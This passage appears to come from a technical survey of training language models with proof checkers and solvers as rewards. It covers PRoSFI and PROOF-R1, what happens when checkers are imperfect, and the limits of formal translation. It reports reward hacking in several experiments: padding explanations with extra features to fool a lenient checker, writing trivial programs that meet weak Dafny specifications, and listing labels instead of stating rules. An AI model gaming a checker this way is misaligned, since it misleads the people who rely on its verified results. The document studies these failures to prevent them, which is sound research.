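The two-step derivation of Alex's access earns 1, and the response that reasons from "engineers are managers" earns 0.3. The response that wrongly denies Alex access, then corrects itself and gives a complete valid derivation, also earns 0.3 because one of its steps fails, even though the answer doesn't depend on that step. There is no bonus per step, so padding a response with trivial steps doesn't raise its reward.

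PRoSFI's reward is gated, so the training guarantee for gated rewards applies to it. If all eight responses sampled for a GRPO update reach the right answer but only two pass every check, an outcome reward gives all eight the same score and the update changes nothing. Under PRoSFI, the two verified responses each get a credit of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58, so right answers that rest on a failed step become less likely.

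Chen and colleagues trained on 769 problems from ProverQA and compared PRoSFI with an outcome reward on the same base model. They call a response sound if its answer is right and its reasoning is valid.

| Test set and reward | Right answers | Sound responses | Sound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA hard, outcome reward | 91.3% | 22.0% | 24% |
| ProverQA hard, PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 82% |
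| Harder new problems, outcome reward | 87.0% | 11.9% | 14% |
| Harder new problems, PRoSFI | 91.9% | 56.1% | 61% |

Training on answers alone raised accuracy on the hard problems from 46% to 91% but soundness only from 9% to 22%. With the prover in the reward, accuracy barely changed but soundness more than tripled. Results were similar on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. With eight characters, one more than in any training puzzle, soundness was 47.9% after training on answers and 80.9% after PRoSFI.

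A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the reasoning to produce these soundness figures. The researchers had a good reason to use one, since the prover checks only the listed formulas and they wanted to assess the whole response. But this means the best evidence for prover-based training depends on the kind of judge that Cao and colleagues distrust. The judge's mistakes could account for some of the 54-point gap, but they would have to favour PRoSFI's more orderly responses by a wide margin to account for all of it.

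### PROOF-R1: credit for each step

PRoSFI signals that a response contains a failed step but does not identify which one. Zhang and colleagues designed PROOF-R1 to assign credit step by step. As in PRoSFI, each step contains dependencies, a conclusion and the name of a rule.

The verifier reads the steps in order and keeps two lists of trusted conclusions. A conclusion enters the first list if it passes the solver's test and each of its dependencies is a premise or already on the list. To enter the second, stricter list, the step must also apply the rule it names. A step can draw a valid conclusion and still fail this requirement, for example by naming the wrong rule.

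A further check tests whether the step makes any progress in the proof. A step scores 0 if it is malformed, 0.1 if it is well-formed but its conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if it is valid but fails the rule check or the progress check, and 1 if it passes every check. Some rules are harder to apply than others, so training subtracts from each step's score the recent average $b_\rho$ for steps that use the same rule $\rho$. At update 100, the error in predicting a step's score was 0.18 with separate averages and 0.24 with one average for all rules.

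To find the steps that share the credit for a right answer, the software starts from the final conclusion, follows the declared dependencies backwards and marks every step it reaches. The total credit for step $t$ is

$$A_t = \lambda_v\,(R_t - b_\rho) + \lambda_o\, m_t\, \hat{A},$$

where $R_t$ is the step's score, $m_t$ is 1 for a marked step and 0 for any other, $\hat{A}$ is the usual GRPO credit for the answer, and $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_o$ are weights. Training spreads $A_t$ evenly over the tokens of the step. Tokens outside the listed steps, including the free-form analysis that precedes them, get no credit of either sign.

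For example, suppose that six of eight responses are right, the recent average for the rule is 0.7, and both weights are 1.

| Step | Credit from the verifier | Credit from the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, supports a right answer | +0.30 | +0.58 | +0.88 |
| Valid, unused, in a response with a right answer | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Invalid, supports a right answer | −0.60 | +0.58 | −0.02 |
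| Valid, supports a wrong answer | +0.30 | −1.73 | −1.43 |
| Invalid, supports a wrong answer | −0.60 | −1.73 | −2.33 |

Under an outcome reward alone, the invalid step in the third row would have received +0.58, but here its two credits cancel. They don't always cancel, because the balance depends on the weights and on how many responses are right. If only four of the eight are right, the credit for a right answer grows to 1.00 and the invalid step ends up with +0.40, so training makes it more likely. As the second row shows, a valid but unused step can still earn credit, because only the answer's credit depends on whether the step is used. The progress check is meant to catch the most trivial of these steps. In the fourth row, a valid step receives part of the penalty for an error elsewhere in the same derivation.

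Credit for correct answers and credit for valid steps partly conflict. Zhang and colleagues computed the parameter change that each would produce in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at one point in training and measured the angle between the two changes. At 0° the changes would have the same direction, and above 90° each partly undoes the other. The angle was 96.6° in the early layers of the network and 126.6° in the last. The weighted sum of the two still improved both objectives, at least locally, in 195 of the 196 blocks of parameters that they examined.

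### How valid the steps are after training

The four methods use their tools differently and report different things.

| Method | What the tool checks | How training uses the verdict | Evidence on reasoning after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Scripts that the model writes | Screens examples and returns output to the model; not in the reward | Share of "satisfiable" steps, 14.7% to 17.0% |
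| LogicReward | Each step, after translation into Isabelle | Selects responses to imitate or prefer | Hand check of 100 right answers, 11 points above Qwen3-8B |
| PRoSFI | Every listed formula | Full reward only if all pass | 76.1% of responses to hard problems sound, according to a language model |
| PROOF-R1 | Every listed formula, plus the named rule | Credit for each step | Share of steps that pass each check |

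Only PROOF-R1 reports a direct count of valid steps. On ProverQA, the benchmark it trained on, 96.56% of Qwen3-8B's steps passed the solver's check after training, and 94.36% also passed the stricter rule check. The best competing method reached 95.13% and 89.28%. Answer accuracy was already close to its maximum, and two systems that call a model several times per question got slightly more answers right.

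The changes are larger for other models and test sets. PROOF-R1 always trained only on ProverQA, so the FOLIO and ProofWriter rows measure transfer to other problems.

| Model and test set | Right answers | Valid steps | Steps that pass the rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B, ProverQA | 71.8% → 89.3% | 82.6% → 95.0% | 52.5% → 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ProverQA | 46.3% → 54.0% | 50.1% → 54.7% | 9.2% → 23.0% |
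| Qwen3-8B, ProofWriter | 80.9% → 94.9% | 77.07% → 97.57% | 51.8% → 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, FOLIO | 88.9% → 90.9% | 64.46% → 82.58% | 38.87% → 59.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ProofWriter | 48.7% → 67.3% | 66.4% → 73.0% | 15.6% → 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FOLIO | 49.7% → 62.8% | 69.0% → 69.3% | 15.0% → 28.5% |

Validity rises in every row but never reaches 100%, and the size of the gain varies widely. Qwen3-8B gained 18 points on FOLIO, where some proofs need rules about "all" and "some" that never appeared in training. Qwen2.5-7B gained a third of a point on the same problems, although it answered many more of them correctly.

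On the hard split of ProverQA, only 58.74% of the trained Qwen2.5-7B's steps passed the solver's validity check, and 19.38% passed the rule check. Many of the steps that failed the rule check were valid, but their declared rule did not match the inference. A step also fails if it depends on a rejected one, so one early mistake can cause several sound steps after it to fail.

To see how much the solver's verdicts contribute, Zhang and colleagues trained versions with one kind of signal removed. The figures are for the hard split.

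| Version | Qwen2.5-7B, valid steps | Qwen2.5-7B, rule check | Qwen3-8B, valid steps | Qwen3-8B, rule check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the verifier's credit | 40.16% | 11.65% | 82.52% | 57.73% |
| Without tracing which steps support the answer | 44.18% | 16.69% | 93.55% | 85.71% |
| Full method | 58.74% | 19.38% | 93.55% | 90.22% |

The verifier's credit makes a large difference for both models. Tracing the answer's support increases the weaker model's valid steps but not the stronger model's. Both parts also improve accuracy, by at most 7 points.

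These percentages are per step, and errors accumulate over a response. Qwen2.5-7B's saved responses contain 5.4 checkable steps on average. If errors were independent, a per-step pass rate of 96.56% would make 84% of five-step responses fully valid, and the 82.58% rate on FOLIO would make 38% fully valid. The true shares are probably higher because failures cluster, but even the best of these models would regularly produce flawed derivations on the kind of problem it was trained on.

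The pass rates also come from the same checks that supplied the reward, so a model could raise them by learning to write steps that pass easily. For example, it could cut a proof into too many or too few pieces. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by comparing the proof's length with that of a reference proof. After training, proof lengths differed from the reference by a factor of about 1.3 for Qwen3-8B on ProverQA and almost 3 for Qwen2.5-7B on the hard split.

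Results differ between papers, even for the same method. Zhang and colleagues tested PRoSFI as a baseline, starting from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that Chen and colleagues used. No baseline answered more than 40% of questions correctly on Zhang and colleagues' hard split, whereas Chen and colleagues report 93% for PRoSFI on problems from the same source. Chen and colleagues had removed every question whose answer is "uncertain" and divided the rest into training and test sets themselves. Removing those questions raises the accuracy of random guessing, but only to 50%, since "true" and "false" remain. Neither paper explains the rest of the gap.

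## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect checker

Training with rewards makes a model produce more of the responses the checker accepts, including those it accepts wrongly. A checker that makes few errors on the model's responses before training can therefore make many afterward.

### How a small error rate grows

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 10% of its responses, and the checker accepts every right response and 1% of the wrong ones. On the untrained model's responses this checker gives the wrong verdict 0.9% of the time, which sounds good. The right share of the accepted responses is

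$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.10}{0.109} \approx 0.917.$$

A model that learns to write only accepted responses, in their original proportions, earns the full reward every time but is right only 91.7% of the time. False acceptances grow from 0.9% to 8.3% of its responses, and they earn the same reward as right ones. With the same checker, a model that starts out right 1% of the time ends up right about 50% of the time, and one that starts at 0.1% ends up at 9%.

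Training helped in all three cases, but least on the hardest question. Running the same checker on the trained model's responses would not help further, because the checker accepts all of them.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The checker's errors are repeatable, so a wrong response that passes once passes every time. If the checker instead accepted each wrong response at random with probability 1%, a wrong response would earn 0.01 on average and a right one 1. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would then be right 99.95% of the time.
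- Training preserves the proportions among accepted responses. The optimum under a KL penalty does this, because it multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. Without the penalty, any mixture of accepted responses is optimal, including one that is always wrong.
- Training reaches the optimum and treats each question separately. In a real network, if one flaw in the checker pays off on many questions, the model can learn it as a habit, and the wrong share can rise far above 8.3%.

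### Random errors and repeatable errors

Most of the evidence that training tolerates bad checkers concerns random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts right responses with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, regardless of what else they contain. The difference $J = a - b$, known as Youden's index, is the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong responses. When $J$ is positive, training drives the share of wrong responses towards zero, and the errors mainly affect how long this takes. When $J$ is zero, the shares of right and wrong responses drift, and when it is negative, wrong responses come to dominate.

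*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors in this kind of training. In one of them, the training software flipped the verdicts for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. With correct verdicts, it reached 75.9%.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results on programming problems for a grid of checker error rates. The best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when the checker wrongly rejected 5% of right programs and wrongly accepted 5% of wrong ones, 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. At 50% the checker's verdicts carry no information about correctness, so 0.781 is a rough baseline. The run with 30% errors kept about four-fifths of the 5% run's improvement over that baseline. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, so small differences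 mean little.

This tolerance has limits. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. With a KL penalty, random errors can also lower the final accuracy, because the odds of a right response at the optimum grow by a factor of $e^{J/\beta}$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.1$ and $J = 0.2$, this factor is about 7.4, compared with 22,000 for a perfect checker. With these errors, a question that starts at 10% right ends at 45%. With $\beta = 0.001$, the same errors make almost no difference to the optimum.

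Errors do more damage when they depend on something the model can control. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments on simple tasks with flaws deliberately built into the checker. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, training with a correct checker gave 85.6% accuracy, while training with one that wrongly accepted responses containing a particular word gave 0.6%. When an opening phrase triggered the error instead, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger before training and how much reward the trigger added.

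*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicts these outcomes well, because both average over the responses and hide any pattern in the errors. The paper studies artificial checker flaws and notes that real checkers may have several flaws that interact.

### An experiment with an exact measure of the reasoning

In most studies, researchers cannot measure the true quality of the reasoning in every response, so they infer damage from later tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute that quality.

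The task uses access rules like those for Alex's door, but on a larger scale. Each request from a software agent has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the number of earlier violations. An ordered list of rules allows or blocks each request. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to evaluate them all. The language model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. Another program extracts the features that the explanation cites.

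The exact score compares the features an explanation cites with the minimal sufficient reasons for the decision. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision whatever the other features are, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Alex is an engineer and not a manager, so the only minimal sufficient reason for opening the door is the engineer field. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, minus deductions for excess length or a wrong decision. An explanation of Alex's access that cites only the engineer field scores 1. If it also cites the manager field, precision falls to 1/2 while recall stays at 1, so the score is 2/3.

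Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, for 150 updates per run. The reward came from either the exact score or one of seven degraded checkers, and they recorded the exact score of every response in both cases. They tested each final model on 96 requests under rule sets it had not seen. The starting model scored 0.731.

The table gives the results, with two scores where training was run twice. Selection error is the probability that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations with different exact scores, with ties counted as half. The bias column shows whether the checker scores explanations too high or too low on average.

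| Checker in the reward | Flaw | Selection error | Bias | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | None | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous features | 0.209 | High | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Has no precision term | 0.193 | High | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Tests only the stated decision | 0.453 | High | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature at random | 0.080 | Low | 0.821 |
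| Noise, 15% | Same | 0.192 | Low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Same | 0.351 | Low | 0.641 |
| Coarse features | Cannot tell related features apart | 0.036 | High | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.066 | Low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A language model extracts the features | 0.090 | Low | 0.865 |

The sufficiency checker tests only whether the cited features settle the decision, so it does not penalize extra features. At the end of the first run, it gave the model's test explanations an average score of 0.940, while their exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, and the average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also became shorter, so monitoring their length would have missed the change. One late explanation cited eight features,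 five of them irrelevant, and received 1.00 from the sufficiency checker but an exact score of 0.55. Training with the recall-only checker produced the same behaviour, with a reported score of 0.974 and an exact score of 0.692.

The outcome-only checker failed in another way. Almost from the start of training, every response stated the right decision, so all eight responses in a group earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 updates contained no learning signal. The exact score moved to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. The same lack of signal may help explain why, in the PRoSFI experiments, most of the right answers still had unsound reasoning after training on answers alone.

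Random noise mostly weakened learning. At 15% per feature, it corrupts the reading of about 80% of responses, and the model ended below its starting score. Under an earlier training recipe that did not limit the size of each update, the same noise lowered the exact score to 0.083 in a small test. Part of the apparent tolerance to noise therefore comes from the training software.

The last three checkers in the table did little or no harm. The one with outdated rules got the decision wrong for up to 10% of all requests, depending on which rule was missing, yet its models matched those trained on the exact score. Under GRPO, a checker that scores all responses too low but ranks them correctly still gives the right training signal. The language-model judge scored responses too high early in training, and the researchers had informally expected the model to exploit this. But the judge made few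 ranking errors, and its model did as well as the controls.

### Predicting the damage before training

The selection errors come from an audit that needs no trained model. For each of 60 requests, software writes explanations whose cited features are known in advance, ranging from faithful to padded to empty, and the researchers compare the checker's scores with the exact ones. In the first set of runs, the loss of exact score relative to the controls was roughly

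$$\text{damage} \approx \begin{cases} 1.81\, s\, u & \text{if the checker scores too high on average} \\ 0.77\, s\, u & \text{if it scores too low,} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of updates with any learning signal. A generous checker's ranking errors were thus more than twice as harmful as a strict one's. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that a generous checker rewards a bad behaviour that the model can adopt, while a strict one withholds credit from good behaviour and wastes signal.

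They ran one audit before training, but the selection errors in the formula come from a second audit, run after the first set of training runs, so the formula describes those runs and did not predict them. The real test was a replication with different software, two models and several configurations, in which the same four patterns recurred: padding, lack of signal, dilution and no harm. The estimated damage from the sufficiency checker was positive in all ten replication runs and statistically significant in seven.

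The size of the damage did not replicate. It was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new runs, compared with about 0.218 in the original ones, and the two coefficients fell to 0.565 and 0.175. None of the explanations tested, including the number of trained parameters, numerical precision and longer training, accounted for the gap. However, making Phi-3.5-mini more competent through better preliminary training raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, so a checker that looks safe with a weak model may not be safe with a stronger one.

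Replication cannot remove some of the experiment's other limits. The audit compares against an exact score, which is available here only because a program can check all 124,416 requests. Nobody has such a score for reasoning in ordinary language. The exact score also depends on the chosen specification. On five real public rule sets, the padding model cited almost every feature and had the highest average F1 of the six models compared, 0.779, although the differences in F1 were within the margin of error. Training on other public rule sets showed no clear damage, because the task was so easy that many updates carried no signal.

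### Correct verdicts on weak specifications

The flawed checkers above misjudge explanations, but in verified programming a checker can be right every time and still reward the wrong thing. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that a program satisfies its specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs. A program earned the highest reward if it verified and partial credit if it only compiled. The average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

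Tan then inspected the model's outputs for five validation tasks over the course of training. The accepted programs were short and became nearly identical from one checkpoint to the next. The formal specification for one task, about packing cowbells, left out the actual problem and required only that the result not be negative. The model's program returned zero for every input, and the verifier correctly proved that this met the specification.

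A second task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included a function that computes that area. The model's program called the function. Unlike the cowbell program, this one gives the right output for every input, so it is not a false acceptance. It still inflates a measure of ability because it took no skill to write. Tan also saw the model settle on templates that reliably compiled, which the partial credit encouraged. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from each behaviour.

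To address this, Tan filtered the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one on its difficulty, how faithfully its specification captured the problem, and how much of the solution it gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS, the source of the first training set. It also removed trivial tasks, so not every discarded task had a bad specification. On the filtered tasks, the same kind of training peaked at an average reward of 0.247, then fell to 0.097. A larger model, which could make up to four attempts and see the verifier's error messages, went from solving 5.4% of held-out tasks to 31.1%.

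Weak specifications are an even greater risk when the model writes them itself. In specification synthesis, the model receives a finished program and must state what it does. The shortest route to a successful proof is a condition that is always true, which every program satisfies. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, add a test for this. They run the program on sample inputs, and a language model alters the outputs to produce results that the program could never give. A good specification rejects these false results. The reward is

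$$r = \underbrace{0.05}_{\text{readable}} + \underbrace{0.15}_{\text{compiles}} + \underbrace{0.30}_{\text{verifies}} + \underbrace{0.50 \times (\text{share of false results rejected})}_{\text{only if it verifies}}$$

For example, the specification "the door opens for every manager" is true of Alex's door program. The two yes-or-no fields allow four kinds of record, and each has one false result. The specification rejects the two false results that shut out a manager, but accepts the one that shuts out an engineer and the one that lets in someone with neither role. It therefore earns 0.75.

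Without a further safeguard, an empty specification would earn 0.50 for verifying, more than the 0.20 for a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to any response that contains a vacuous condition, changes the program, or makes the verifier assume something without proof.

With the full reward, a seven-billion-parameter model produced at least one verified attempt out of eight for 16.8% of 232 programs, up from 11.2% before reinforcement learning. The share of false results that its specifications rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3% per attempt. In a smaller model, removing the false results from the reward lowered that share from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the credit for verification raised it to 29.4%, but the model had optimized for a finite list of tests, and the verifier could prove fewer of its specifications than before reinforcement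 learning.

These safeguards tie the specification to the program. If the door program has a bug, the specification with the highest reward describes the bug.

### When false acceptances do little damage

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether the repeatable errors of ordinary test suites harm a model, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tasks from MBPP, a set of short programming problems with about three tests each. The experiment used five pairs of 400-update runs. The two runs in each pair differed only in the reward, which came from the original tests in one and from about 100 stricter tests per task in the other.

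The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the stricter ones. On held-out problems, the model trained on the stricter tests was only 0.20 points better than the model trained on the original tests, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 responses that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and judged 47.6% of them wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests or disagreements over conventions.

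The share of false acceptances among rewarded responses did not grow during training. This fits the second assumption of the amplification example, that training preserves the proportions among accepted responses. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong output. A small audit of 16 responses per task before training predicted where the false acceptances would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Two other small models gave similar results on these points.

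The effect was probably small because the wrong programs shared no trick that earned reward across tasks. Training also changed the models little. Accuracy on held-out MBPP problems rose by only two to three points in both arms. The experiment therefore gives little information about a model trained until nearly all its responses pass, which is where the amplification example predicts the most harm.

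Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflicting findings concern different kinds of error. An imperfect checker is good enough when its errors are random flips, subject to the limits above. Wrong answer keys drawn from a model's own typical mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The worst outcomes came from false acceptances that a model could find and reproduce. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. No theory yet covers errors that a model can exploit under GRPO.

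One surveyed case resembles the methods that use solvers. The task was to find a general rule that explains a set of examples, and a deterministic logic program tested only whether the answer gave the right label for each example. Some models learned to list the labels instead of stating a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The reward and the true score diverged after about 250 updates. A stricter checker, which tested whether an answer still held on an equivalent version of the problem, prevented this.

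Z3 normally returns the same verdict on the same formulas, so the errors of a solver-based reward are mostly repeatable and do not average out. In PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 the model also writes the formulas, so it can learn to reproduce a mismatch between a formula and the sentence it stands for.

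## What a proof checker does not check: translation, premises and hidden reasoning

A proof checker works only on formulas, so it cannot detect when a formula mistranslates the original sentence. It also does not test whether the premises are true, or whether the written reasoning is what led the model to its answer. A checker that never errs on formulas can therefore still certify a wrong answer.

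### A correct proof of the wrong formula

P2, the rule that every manager has access, becomes $\forall x\,(\text{Manager}(x) \rightarrow \text{Access}(x))$ in formal logic. Suppose a model reverses it to $\forall x\,(\text{Access}(x) \rightarrow \text{Manager}(x))$, which means that everyone with access is a manager. Since Alex is not a manager (P4), it now follows that he has no access. The solver correctly returns "unsat" for this step, so it verifies an inference that, under the original P2, is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The prose can still read "managers have access", because the solver checks only the formulas.

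A consistency test on all four premises would expose this error, since P1 and P3 together imply that Alex has access. But if the question didn't mention that Alex is an engineer, the formulas would pass the test, and the solver would certify "no" although the right answer is "uncertain".

Some sentences have more than one correct translation into formal logic. "Every engineer reports to a manager" can mean that each engineer has some manager or that one manager supervises them all, and only the second reading implies that any two engineers share a manager. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites an audit in which up to 48% of the sentences in collections of formalized text had several legitimate readings.

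PROOF-R1 avoids most of this problem because its benchmark supplies the premises in both ordinary language and formal logic, so the model only has to write formulas for its own conclusions. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to review 2,000 steps without seeing the solver's verdicts. It agreed with Z3 on all 1,185 steps that Z3 had marked valid and on 767 of the 772 marked invalid. Like Isabelle's agreement with Z3, this is not evidence about translation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks leave out much of ordinary language, including ambiguity and unstated background knowledge.

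### Assumptions that a model adds

LogicReward has to deal with unstated knowledge directly. Suppose P3 said that Alex is a software engineer. Isabelle treats "software engineer" and "engineer" as unrelated terms, so it would reject the conclusion that Alex has access, although readers would accept it. Xu and colleagues therefore tell the model to include in each step an assumption that is common sense or otherwise reasonable in context, which they call "soft unification". Here, assuming that every software engineer is an engineer lets the proof succeed and matches the question's intended meaning.

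For two randomly chosen responses to each question, the model also tries to repair the steps that Isabelle rejects. It receives the error message and revises its assumption until Isabelle accepts the step or the process reaches a limit. The fallacy about Alex would pass once the model had added "Only managers have access". This assumption conflicts with P1 and P3, but the step doesn't cite them.

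Such a repair is always possible. For any premises $d_1, \dots, d_k$ and any conclusion $c$, the assumption

$$(d_1 \wedge \dots \wedge d_k) \rightarrow c$$

makes the step valid. It is also the weakest assumption that does so, because any other assumption that closes the gap implies it. If a model may assume whatever it likes, the prover's acceptance therefore gives no information about the original step. Everything depends on whether the assumption is justified. One way to judge this is to ask whether a reader who knows the question but not the conclusion would grant it. Such a reader would grant that software engineers are engineers but would have no reason to grant that only managers have access.

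LogicReward's score does not include such a test, because its premise validity measure compares only the cited premises with the question. Xu and colleagues examined 300 instances and found that some rejected steps were invalid, while others only left an assumption unstated. After the revisions, the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.60. They take this as evidence of better reasoning, but the score would also rise if the model had assumed its conclusions.

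*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each reasoning step into logic and uses Z3 to test whether the step follows from what has been established so far. If the step neither follows nor leads to a contradiction, a language model proposes further premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The software adds those consistent with the established statements and tests the step again. The output lists every premise, so a person can see what they must accept to accept the conclusion.

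Most of the accepted reasoning depends on these premises. Premise generation raised the share of reasoning chains the software accepted from 3.3% to 45.2% on ProofWriter, a set of rule-based puzzles, and from 0.6% to 15.2% on questions about tax law.

A consistency test is a weak filter for new premises, as one of the paper's examples shows. Charlie was born in 2005, and the model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, so Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Feng and colleagues write that the false claim "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict this premise, but someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. Z3 would find the claim consistent but unsupported, and the model would look for another premise. If proposed as a premise, "Charlie is at most 15" would itself pass the consistency test. To get a contradiction, the software would also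 need a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one.

Feng and colleagues add a second filter, a language model that judges the premises. Depending on the benchmark, it rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable and 87% to 96% of the premises drawn from the context as grounded in it. The logic connecting the premises is machine-checked, but accepting them still relies on a language model.

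### What cannot be derived and what is false

A translation can also fail because the question and the checker use "false" in different senses. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, compared the labels of a logic benchmark called LEMO with Lean's verdicts. A rule-based program, not a language model, translated 187 questions into Lean and generated the proofs. Lean accepted a proof for 104 of the 105 questions labelled "true" (99.0%), but only 30 of the 82 labelled "false" (36.6%).

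LEMO uses the closed-world assumption, under which any statement that doesn't follow from the premises counts as false. In Lean, showing that a statement is false requires a proof of its negation. Without P3, the premises don't settle whether Alex has access, so Lean can prove neither answer, but under the closed-world assumption the answer is "no". Lean confirmed none of the 20 "false" labels in the part of LEMO from which the researchers had removed an essential rule.

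Which convention is right depends on the source of the information. Alex's absence from the list of engineers is good evidence that he isn't one if the premises come from a complete staff directory, but not if they come from a few remarks in an email. A certificate for "no" is therefore ambiguous unless it states the convention. To handle this in training, Bao and colleagues use Lean only to confirm "true" answers and check "false" ones with a simple program that applies the rules step by step.

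When premises contradict each other, LEMO's rule is to stop and answer "false" to every question, whereas in Lean a contradiction proves every statement and its negation.

### How accurate translation is

Measuring translation errors requires a reference that doesn't come from the model under test. Clark and Katz build one from a hand-written grammar of English. Their software parses a sentence, derives the readings that the grammar allows, and converts each into a formula by fixed rules. Z3 then tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to one of these formulas. The software certifies the translation if it finds a match, rejects it if it has searched all the readings and none matches, and abstains if the search is incomplete or inconclusive.

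Clark and Katz tested translations by three small language models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. On three standard sets of logic puzzles, between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the reference. On a new benchmark of longer sentences, only 23% matched, and more than two-fifths were not well-formed formulas. They chose these models because they are cheap to run, so the figures don't show how well the leading models of 2026 translate.

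Language models were also poor judges of translations. For the longer sentences, Clark and Katz took 1,000 correct formulas and made one change to each, such as reversing an implication. The best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the altered ones. The grammar-based check classified all 2,000 formulas correctly.

Solving the puzzles from the translated sentences with a program that reasons without error shows the effect on final answers. The table compares the best single model, whose translations are not checked, to a system that answers only if the grammar-based check has certified every sentence.

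| Benchmark | Unchecked: right, of those answered | Unchecked: coverage | Certified: right, of those answered | Certified: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 87.2% | 47% | 100% | 25.5% |
| RuleTaker | 88.9% | 71% | 100% | 70.2% |
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 53% | 100% | 56.7% |

The certified system answered about 23,600 questions without an error. On PrOntoQA, its coverage was higher than the best single model's because it could choose among translations from all three models.

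This result is impressive but narrow. Puzzle sentences follow a few templates, and Clark and Katz used a language model to help write conversion rules for each benchmark's conventions. Certification also relies on the grammar producing readings that people would intend. In five cases, the check certified a sentence of the form "Some A is not P" as "No A is P". In the office example, "some engineer does not have access" would become "no engineer has access", which would deny Alex access. Clark and Katz report 100% accuracy by counting such cases as genuine ambiguity, although they concede that speakers would not ordinarily intend the "No A is P" reading.

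Reported accuracy can also depend on which sentences the researchers leave out. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a paper on translating English into temporal logic, reports 96.4% and 100% on its two strictest test sets, but its researchers had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data as ambiguous or inconsistent. For driving laws, the main obstacle was a gap in the vocabulary, the list of basic facts that a formula can mention.

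Companies already sell checks that rely on translation. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use a method by Bayless and co-authors in which language models translate a written policy into formal rules. Each rule appears in both logic and ordinary language, so a person can compare the two versions. Byron Cook, who leads the group, gives no error rate in his interview with Nihill, *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*.

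The advertised accuracy of any such product would not be enough to judge its reliability. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, so it depends on how many of the tested statements were correct. If 99% of a chatbot's statements are correct, a check that accepts everything is 99% accurate and catches no errors. In Clark and Katz's test on longer sentences, a check that rejected everything would have been 76.9% accurate. Soundness depends on how many wrong statements a check accepts. A buyer needs to know that number and the check's coverage, both measured on text like their own.

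### Premises that are false

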